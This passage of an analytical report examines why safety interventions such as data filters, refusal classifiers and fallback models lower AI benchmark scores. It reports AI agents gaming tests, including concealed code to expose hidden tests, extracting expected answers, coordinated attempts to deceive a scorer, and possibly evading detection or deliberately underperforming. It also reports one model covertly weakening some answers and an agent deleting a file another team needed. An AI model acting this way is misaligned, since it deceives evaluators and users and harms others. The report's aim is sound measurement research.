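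In the other rows, Lambada scores rose by eight to ten points after training that had nothing to do with predicting the last word of a passage, and MMLU scores fell after training on MMLU's own practice questions. A filter that happens to change the mix of formats in the data could plausibly cause swings of this size, so gaps on these general benchmarks call for caution. Repeating the check takes little compute, since the extra training used about 36 million tokens, compared with 550 billion for the original run. If the extra training shrinks the gap between two models, the format probably caused the part that disappears.

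### Leaked questions

Public benchmark questions appear online in code repositories, research papers and forum posts, often with their answers. A model trained on those pages can score points by recalling the answers from memory. Filters remove some of these pages by accident. For example, a filter that uses a list of pathogen terms will catch almost any page that quotes WMDP's biology questions.

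Suppose 100 questions in a 1,000-question test have leaked into the training data, and a model would score 60 percent without having seen them. The model trained on unfiltered data remembers all 100 leaked answers and gets 540 of the other 900 questions right, so it scores 64 percent. The model trained on filtered data, with the leaked pages removed, scores 60 percent. The four-point drop comes entirely from 40 leaked questions that the unfiltered model could answer only from memory.

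Developers can look for leaks by searching the training data for runs of, say, 13 words that also appear in a test question. They can then delete the matching passages before training, or score the model separately on leaked and clean questions. In the example, the two models would differ by 40 points on the leaked questions and score the same on the rest. The search misses translations and paraphrases, and it can wrongly flag a question that quotes a famous text.

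Outsiders usually can't search the training data for leaked questions, but they can test the model. If it is given the first half of a question and completes the rest word for word, the question was probably in its training data. It also suggests a leak if the model assigns a much higher probability to the original wording than to a faithful paraphrase.

Leaked answers can't explain why WMDP is so easy to guess. The benchmark came out in March 2024, and Llama 3.3, which has a reported knowledge cutoff of December 2023, still picked the right option 54.7 percent of the time without seeing the question. That was more often than the other two models O'Brien and colleagues used to find shortcut questions.

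The most direct way to check for leaked questions is to write new ones of the same kind. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) did this in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, writing roughly 1,200 problems to match GSM8K in style and difficulty. Some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems, but the leading models did about equally well on both sets, so the new problems are unlikely to be much harder. The models that lost more points also tended to assign a higher probability to GSM8K's own text, as expected if that text was in their training data. The relationship was only moderate, so leaked questions probably don't explain the whole drop.

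A developer who suspects that a filter removed leaked questions could test the models trained with and without it on both the old questions and new ones. If the filtered model scores lower on the old questions but equally well on the new ones, the filter removed answers that the other model had memorised. If it scores lower by the same amount on both sets, it has lost some ability.

Keeping the questions secret prevents most leaks. For this reason, the security company Gray Swan doesn't publish the questions behind its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests. But secrecy also stops outsiders from auditing the questions, so readers have to trust that the company's questions are sound.

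### Guesses

Suppose a model has learned the answers to 600 of 1,000 four-option questions. If it guesses on the other 400, it will get about 100 of them right and score about 70 percent. If it replies "I don't know" to those 400, it will score 60 percent. Training the model to reply "I don't know" instead of guessing therefore lowers its score by about 10 points, even though it can still answer the same 600 questions and gives users about 300 fewer wrong answers.

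Subtracting a penalty $p$ for each wrong answer can remove this advantage. The two strategies earn the same score if

$$700 - 300p = 600$$

so $p$ must be one third of a point. For questions with $k$ options, the penalty that makes blind guessing worthless is $1/(k-1)$.

Real models can't identify exactly which questions they can answer. If the more honest model also answers "I don't know" to 50 questions it could have answered correctly, its score falls to 55 percent. With the penalty, the guessing model scores 60 percent and the honest one still scores 55, so the remaining five-point gap comes from the answers it withheld. The other 10 points of the original 15-point drop were credit the guessing model hadn't earned.

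Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that ordinary scoring encourages models to invent facts. They asked a leading open model for Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Under a scoring rule that gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else, guessing is the right strategy, because even a small chance of a point is better than the zero a model gets for admitting ignorance.

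"Why Language Models Hallucinate" reviews ten popular benchmarks, including GPQA, MMLU-Pro and SWE-bench, where a model has to fix real software bugs. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception was WildBench, where another model grades the replies on a scale, but even there "I don't know" might score lower than a passable reply containing invented facts.

Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold $t$ in each question and subtract $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. A model that is right with probability $q$ then expects

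$$q - (1-q)\frac{t}{1-t}$$

points from answering. This is positive only if $q$ is greater than $t$. A threshold of 0.25 gives the penalty of one third, 0.5 gives a penalty of 1, and 0.9 gives a penalty of 9. (For 0.75 the formula gives 3, although the paper prints 2.)

On a question with four options, a penalty of one third of a point cancels the average gain only from blind guessing. A model that can rule out one option has a one-in-three chance of guessing right, so it still gains a ninth of a point on average. How confident a model should be before it answers depends on the use. A wrong drug dose is far worse than no answer, while a wrong crossword suggestion does almost no harm. Kalai and colleagues accept that any single confidence threshold is somewhat arbitrary, and think it matters more that the instructions state it. A model that adapts to the stated threshold can then do well at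 any threshold.

The mathematics here is simple and correct, but it is less certain that scoring is a main reason why models still invent facts. That also requires developers to choose or train their models for high benchmark scores, which is plausible, but Kalai and colleagues argue for it without testing it. There is some evidence that models respond to the incentive. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) describes training that gives a model a partial reward for "I don't know". A moderate reward significantly reduced wrong answers without severely reducing accuracy, particularly in larger models. Some loss of accuracy is expected because the model gives up its lucky guesses.

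Kalai and colleagues doubt that new tests for invented facts will help much while the best-known benchmarks still reward guessing. Some evaluators have built the penalty into new tests anyway. In 2025, the testing company Artificial Analysis introduced *AA-Omniscience*, which subtracts a point for each wrong answer to a factual question and nothing for declining. By the formula above, answering raises the model's expected score only when it is more than 50 percent sure.

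### Cheating

An agent is a model that works through a task by itself, for example by running programs and editing files. A program usually checks the result. If the task is to repair software, the check may be a set of tests the software must pass. The agent can pass by repairing the software, or by finding the expected outputs and copying them in. Researchers call the second approach reward hacking. Training an agent not to do it can lower its benchmark score.

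In December 2026, Gray Swan published how often 20 models cheat, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario, in which an agent had to free up space in shared storage and deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using. The table gives the percentage of runs in which each model cheated, for some of the 20 models.

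| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6 |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8 |

The difference between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be chance, but neighbouring models are harder to rank. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5, for example, runs from 1.2 to 7.8 percent. Gray Swan pays for these tests itself, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

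These rates don't translate directly into benchmark points, because an agent may cheat on a task it could have solved honestly, or cheat and fail anyway. The rate also depends on the setup. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. When the instructions said that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 percent of agents cheated in the first round. Among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 94 percent cheated. Anyone comparing two models therefore has to give them the same instructions and record of earlier work.

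Cheating also occurs in tests of dangerous abilities. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that all five models in a set of cybersecurity tests by AISI used forbidden shortcuts without being prompted to. AISI searched the records with an automatic monitor that misses some cases, so the true rates are probably higher than it reported. In July 2026, according to Faisal, about 1,200 OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity benchmark exchanged more than 70,000 messages, looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer.

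### Scores without the gamed runs

Cheating can have a very large effect on a score. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. It measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task it put concealed code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests, and in another it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways.

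| Treatment of runs with cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* notes that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had reached at least 16 hours, so GPT-5.6 Sol is either somewhat behind it or far ahead, depending on how cheating is counted. Only five of METR's 228 tasks would take a person 16 hours or more, so all the longer estimates are unreliable. The news site gentic.news reports an earlier case in which OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had a time horizon of about 5.7 hours if gamed runs counted as failures, and a much longer one if they counted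 as successes.

None of the three methods of scoring cheated tasks recovers an agent's true ability. Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks, solves 50 honestly, passes 20 by cheating and fails 30. Its score is 70 percent if cheating counts as success and 50 percent if it counts as failure. The second figure is probably too low, because the agent might have solved some of the 20 tasks honestly. Discarding those tasks gives 50 out of 80, or 62.5 percent, but this assumes they are as easy as the rest, and agents may well cheat most on the hardest tasks. In METR's case, discarding the runs also left no data for several long tasks.

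Suppose the developer then trains the agent not to cheat. It attempts the 20 tasks honestly and solves eight of them, so its score is 58 percent by any of the three methods. That is 12 points lower than before if the benchmark doesn't detect cheating, and eight points higher if it counts cheating as failure. The agent's ability to solve the tasks honestly may not have changed. To find out, the developer would have to rerun the original agent on the 20 tasks after closing the loopholes.

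A lower rate of detected cheating doesn't always mean that an agent has become more honest. METR warns that if later models misbehave much less often, they may have learned to avoid detection. An agent that hides its cheating keeps the points, so its benchmark score would fall less than that of an agent that had stopped cheating. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants loopholes in the tasks of a popular command-line benchmark, so that a program can reliably detect when an agent uses one. Evaluators can then recompute a score without relying on a person or another model to recognise the cheating, although an agent could still find a loophole that nobody planted.

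## How AI developers report and interpret the drops

Many of these checks need material only the developer has, such as the unfiltered model, the answers to each item and the log of refusals. Everyone else depends on what the developer puts in a launch post or a system card, the document on testing and safety that often accompanies a new model. Some developers now publish scores with and without a safety intervention, but rarely in enough detail to explain the difference.

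### Moonshot's filtered model

In October 2026 the Chinese AI company Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model with downloadable weights, and reported how much a data filter had lowered one of the model's scores. The company's Kimi blog describes the model as the earlier Kimi K3 with much more post-training. Maier (2026) writes in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model's hacking ability rose as Moonshot scaled up this training. The company traced the rise to security material in the mid-training data (text used between pre-training and post-training) and to security tasks in reinforcement learning. It removed both and kept general programming tasks. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), Moonshot did not want a model with open weights to advance the frontier of hacking ability.

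The company measured the effect with its own test, built from recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model gets the source code, a short hint and the compiled program, and has three attempts to make the program run code that the model chooses. The percentages below come from Constantin (2026), *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, and the last column is inferred from them.

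| Model | Tasks solved | Number solved, if there are 21 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% | 7 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, filtered (released) | 81.0% | 17 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% | 18 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, unfiltered | 90.5% | 19 |

The filter lowered the score by 9.5 points, or about 10 percent of the unfiltered score. Compared with what the new model had gained over its predecessor, the cut is

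$$\frac{90.5 - 81.0}{90.5 - 33.3} = 0.17$$

or 17 percent. This is the most useful scale for judging Moonshot's aim, because it shows that about five sixths of the new hacking ability remained in the released model. The share of tasks the model failed also doubled, from 9.5 to 19 percent, which makes the same cut look large. Allowing three attempts hides some of the loss as well. If all the tasks were equally hard and the attempts independent, these scores would mean that the unfiltered model succeeds on 54 percent of single attempts and the filtered one on 43 percent.

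None of these accounts gives the number of tasks, but if each score is the share of tasks solved, a test with fewer than 200 tasks could produce all four percentages only if the number of tasks were a multiple of 21. With 21 tasks, the filtered model solved two fewer than the unfiltered one. If the two versions agreed on every other task and the filter had no effect, there would be a one in four chance that both disagreements favored the unfiltered model. With 63 tasks, the difference would be six, and the same calculation gives a chance of one in 64. It would be surprising if removing the security data had no effect, but with only 21 tasks, the size of that effect would be almost unknown. Moonshot's claim that its model is behind DeepSeek's would also rest on a single task.

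An unpublished test leaves other possibilities open:

- The filtered model may have refused some tasks, which would make part of the drop withheld answers.
- Public write-ups of recently disclosed flaws often include working attacks. If the removed data contained some of these, the unfiltered model may have solved a few tasks from memory.
- AsiaOne describes the unfiltered model only as a similar version, so the two may differ in more than the filter.

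Moonshot treats the drop as intended, which is probably right for much of it. But the published comparison doesn't measure whether filtering also weakened abilities Moonshot meant to keep. K3.1 Pro scored 65.7 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of technical work on the command line, against 66.4 percent for Claude Opus 5.5. The model is clearly good at programming, but its score doesn't show how well an unfiltered version would have done. A version that finds fewer flaws might also be less useful to people who defend old software, and Moonshot itself argues that open models help them.

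Maier suggests that other developers could report the same comparison, and they should. Outsiders can't easily repeat Moonshot's comparison, because the company would have to release the more dangerous model. Moonshot could instead give both versions to a body such as AISI, and publish the number of tasks and the results for each without describing the flaws.

### The dispute over Claude Fable 5

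On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, a model then available only to a few trusted partners. Fable 5 has extra classifiers that flag requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and building leading AI models, as well as attempts to copy the model by training on its answers. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models, a flagged request in Anthropic's apps goes to an older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the user sees a notice. In the API, the interface programmers use, the service blocks the request by default and returns a reason.

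Outside evaluators then had to decide whether to count Opus 4.8's answers to the flagged questions. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the AI newsletter The Batch, reports that the company Vals AI published two scores, one that included those answers and one that counted every refusal as a failure. On GPQA Diamond, a 198-question subset of the science test GPQA, these were 93.2 and 55.6 percent, so Opus 4.8's answers accounted for about 38 of the 93 points. The table compares Vals AI's scores with Anthropic's for Mythos 5 and adds two programming tests for which Anthropic reported scores for both models.

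| Test | Mythos 5 | Fable 5, with fallback answers | Fable 5, refusals as failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 94.1 | 93.2 | 55.6 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 88.0 | 84.3 | not given |
| SWE-bench Pro | 80.3 | 80 | not given |

The 55.6 percent score is a very poor measure of the model's knowledge of science, since the same weights score 94.1 percent without the extra classifiers. It fairly measures what a programmer would get from the API without turning on the fallback. The 93.2 percent score measures a service made of two models. All three scores are correct, but a reader who saw only one of them would probably misunderstand it.

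Averages can hide these drops. On Vals AI's overall index, counting refusals as failures lowered the score only from 75.14 to 74.92 percent, because few of its tasks set off the classifiers. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic as reporting that more than 95 percent of early sessions involved no fallback, and that in those sessions Fable 5 performed effectively as well as Mythos 5. But the fallback rate was about 8 percent on the Intelligence Index, a set of ten tests run by Artificial Analysis, 20.9 percent on Terminal-Bench 2.1, and about 35 percent on Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks. Benchmarks contain a much larger share of difficult science and engineering than ordinary conversations do. The 95 percent figure is reassuring for most users, but it doesn't show how often a biologist would encounter a fallback.

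On Terminal-Bench 2.1, Fable 5 scored 3.7 points lower than Mythos 5. If the two did equally well on trials without a fallback, Fable 5 must have scored about $3.7/0.209 \approx 18$ points lower on the 20.9% of trials that fell back to Opus 4.8. That is much larger than the 5.3-point gap between Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 working alone. Opus 4.8 may be unusually weak on the flagged tasks, or taking over a half-finished task may be harder than starting it. Chance could also account for part of the difference, since the test has only 89 tasks.

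Agents' Last Exam compared models on the tasks that Fable 5 had completed without a switch to another model. Fable 5 passed 22.8 percent of them, against 15.8 percent for Opus 4.8 and 23.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. This comparison covers only the tasks that the classifiers let through. The evaluators had to search the logs to find the others, because Anthropic's programming tool recorded changes of model there but not in the answers.

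The Batch concludes that the safeguards made it impossible to measure Fable 5's capabilities directly. That was a reasonable complaint about one safeguard that users couldn't see, but it is too strong for the visible safeguards, because an evaluator can identify the flagged requests and report them separately.

When first released, Fable 5 gave deliberately weakened answers to some requests about building leading AI models, without telling the user. *Behold Mythos!*, another article in The Batch, lists the methods described in the original system card, including altering the prompt and steering the model's internal activity. A weakened answer looks like a mistake, so an evaluator would count it as a lack of ability. Anthropic estimated that the restriction would affect 0.03 percent of traffic, but the share could be much higher on a benchmark of AI engineering.

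Researchers objected within hours. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that Anthropic apologised and agreed to make the restriction visible. The system card's changelog for 11 June confirms that these requests now fall back to an Opus model, as other flagged requests do. The change fixed the measurement problem but left the restriction in place.

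### What Anthropic changed in September

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 again gives scores for one set of weights under two sets of safeguards. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9 percent and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8 percent. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) quotes a launch-page footnote that attributes the gap to tasks on which "our earlier, less precise cyber safeguards intervened". In this report's terms, Anthropic interprets the drop as withheld answers, including some on work the classifiers should have allowed.

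This explanation is more convincing than it would be for two separately trained models, because the weights are identical. The size of the gap is less certain, because Anthropic gives a standard error of 1.6 to 2 points for each score. The 5.1-point gap is therefore only about two standard errors, and the true gap could be anywhere from roughly zero to ten points. paddo treats it as a definite five-point loss on tasks that have nothing to do with cybersecurity. The system card's description of the 66 tasks emphasises biology, physics and engineering, but it doesn't rule out that a few involve security. A count of the blocked tasks, with a sentence describing each, would settle this.

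Anthropic also treats blocked tasks differently from test to test. paddo quotes it as scoring them zero on OSWorld and AutomationBench, two tests of office and computer work, while on Terminal-Bench 2.1 in June a fallback model finished them. Results on ProgramBench, in which a model must rebuild a program from its compiled version, are harder to interpret. In June, Anthropic gave no score for Fable 5 because the cyber classifiers block this kind of task. In September it listed 86.3 percent, with no fallback rate in the passage on ProgramBench. The score might come from Fable 5 under looser safeguards, from a fallback model, or from a run with the safeguards off.

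Safeguards can even lower a safety score. According to paddo, the classifiers in one test of attacks on Fable 5.1 sent 64 percent of requests to a fallback model. No attack succeeded on the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself, so every successful attack was against a fallback model. The fallback models were more vulnerable, so a test of the whole service makes Fable 5.1 itself look less safe than it is.

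Anthropic has also attributed lower scores to the way a benchmark is graded. On FrontierCode, a test of software repairs, Fable 5.1 at its best setting scored 50.9 percent on the main set of tasks, against 53.5 percent for Fable 5. Anthropic says that the grader fails any change to a file outside the task, even a correct one, and that Fable 5.1 makes more small additions when it works at greater length. A developer of a filtered model might make the same argument, though a safety intervention didn't cause this drop.

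The evidence that extra edits lowered the score is fairly good. The share of repairs that met the correctness criteria kept rising with effort while the total score fell, and an instruction to be brief reduced the extra edits. Anthropic also left the official score unchanged. But a programmer who asked for one repair and has to review four unrequested edits has more work to do, so the lower score partly reflects a real drawback. On DeepSWE, another programming test, Anthropic reviewed failing transcripts and found valid solutions that the hidden tests had rejected, but reviewing only the failures can't show how many faulty solutions passed.

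### Refusals by the model and by the service

A company can change overnight how often its service blocks requests, without retraining the model. BioTIER, SecureBio's test of biology refusals, distinguishes these blocks from refusals the model writes itself. Its scores include the share of hazardous prompts that get no help and the share of harmless and borderline prompts that get an answer.

When SecureBio retested Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, the share of hazardous prompts refused had risen from 46 to 74 percent. The model wrote all the refusals itself in the first test, but almost all the refusals in the second were blocks by the service. SecureBio infers that Google added or tightened a classifier, which fits the evidence better than retraining does.

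Claude Opus 5.5 changed in the other direction, answering 37.3 percent of the harmless and borderline prompts on 29 October 2026 and 56.7 percent a week later, while still refusing about 99 percent of the hazardous ones. SecureBio attributes the increase to the service blocking fewer prompts. If Opus 5.5 answered the questions on a biology benchmark at the same rates and got 90 percent of those answers right, its score would rise from 34 to 51 percent in a week with no change in its knowledge. A benchmark result for a hosted model therefore needs a date, and results for two models tested a month apart may not be comparable.

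Looser blocking isn't always an improvement. The share of hazardous prompts that xAI's Grok 4.7 refused fell from 88.5 to about 80 percent in a month, also because of fewer blocks. The model already answered nearly all the harmless prompts, so looser blocking helped its users little.

The Safety Index in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) covers a wider range of harms. It combines the refusal rate on harmful requests with the answer rate on harmless requests of the same type, and gives refusals more weight. The launch article also considers separately whether the API or the model refused. Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' own services, and runs open models locally without any classifiers. This setup is sensible for estimating what a determined attacker could get, but it means that a closed model's score measures the service as well as the training,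 which is all that an open model's score measures.

Any combined score also depends on the weight given to each part. In the BioTIER results, Opus 5.5 refuses about 99 percent of hazardous prompts and answers 57 percent of the others, while Grok 4.7 refuses 80 percent and answers about 98 percent. In a simple weighted average, Opus 5.5 scores higher only if refusals get more than about 68 percent of the weight. People who disagree about that weight can still use the two rates separately.

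### What the published reports leave out

The main summary in Anthropic's June system card has 26 rows of scores, and only four include both Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic does state which model it tested, and those four direct comparisons are more than many readers could have worked out for themselves. But Fable 5's scores are missing for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, and for a biology test, where the classifiers would probably lower scores the most.

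The company reports less about filtered training data. The training data sections of both system cards mention cleaning and filtering methods, including deduplication and classification, but give no scores from a model trained without them. Anthropic's 2025 filtering experiment showed that such a comparison is possible with small models. Moonshot reported a comparison for a full-sized model, but accounts of its release show results only for the test it wanted the model to do worse on. A developer could test the filter on small models with several training runs, then check one or two results on the large model.

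OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 reports that the new models scored slightly lower than their predecessor on some biology tests, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. OpenAI had also adjusted when the models refuse high-risk requests, after finding them easier to trick. The lower scores could come from more refusals, random variation or a real loss of ability. Mowshowitz also worries that the models may have recognised the test and deliberately done badly, but does not present this as a finding. Refusal counts on the biology tests would help to decide between these explanations.

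### Incentives to read a drop one way

Companies that sell models have a reason to call a drop harmless, because customers pay more for a model they believe has lost nothing. Anthropic had confidentially filed to sell shares to the public just over a week before it released Fable 5. The claim that most sessions matched Mythos 5 may well be true, but it also serves Anthropic's commercial interests.

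Developers have an incentive to make the drop in the target domain look large. Moonshot faced scrutiny from Washington, and in the week before the release, China had proposed export controls on some AI hacking tools. A company in that position benefits from a visible cut in hacking ability, especially alongside a programming score close to those of the best American models. The figures may be accurate, but the incentive is a reason to ask for the number of tasks and the unfiltered version's programming scores.

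Some people benefit if safety measures appear to lower a model's performance a lot. A developer who opposes a proposed rule can cite the benchmark points its models would lose, and a company that sells restricted access to a less guarded model benefits if the public version looks weaker. Researchers have a milder form of the same incentive, because a new method for reducing the alignment tax looks more impressive if older methods lowered scores a lot.

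Safety can also be a cover for commercial motives. Critics of the hidden restriction on Fable 5 pointed out that Anthropic could still use its best model for AI research while limiting everyone else. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, said the restriction strengthened the argument that safety was an excuse for monopolistic behaviour. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid speeding up developers with weaker safeguards. If a restriction is visible, a benchmark can measure how much ability users lost, but not the motive behind it.

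### What a report should contain

Someone who reads that a safety intervention lowered a score needs the following information to judge whether the model got worse:

1. The scores of both versions, and every known difference between them. For filtered data this includes the amount of training and whatever replaced the removed text.
2. The number of items, how many the safer model lost and gained, and the standard error of the difference. If the developer calls the drop insignificant, it should also give the largest loss the test could not rule out.
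3. Separate scores for the target domain, nearby domains and unrelated subjects, with the boundaries fixed before the test. Subjects on which reasonable users disagree belong in a group of their own.
4. Counts of refusals by the model, blocks by the service, answers from a fallback model, and replies that the scoring program could not read. The score should appear both with fallback answers and with refusals counted as failures, and both versions should also be scored on the items the safer one answered itself.
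5. The score for guessing and, for multiple-choice tests, a score in a second format such as cloze.
6. The share of the drop that comes from faulty, offensive or leaked items. The developer should publish the labels and explain who assigned them and whether they knew the results.
7. For agents, the number of runs with detected cheating, and the score with those runs counted as failures and as successes.
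8. The date of the test, the version of the safeguards, and a new score when the safeguards change.
9. The cost of restoring what the model lost, including the cost of finding the data, if anyone can download the weights.

Most of this list requires no new experiments, because the developer already has the results for each benchmark item and the service's logs. The exceptions are a second training run and the cost of restoring the lost ability, which are expensive to obtain for a large model. A developer who can't afford them could report them for a smaller model.
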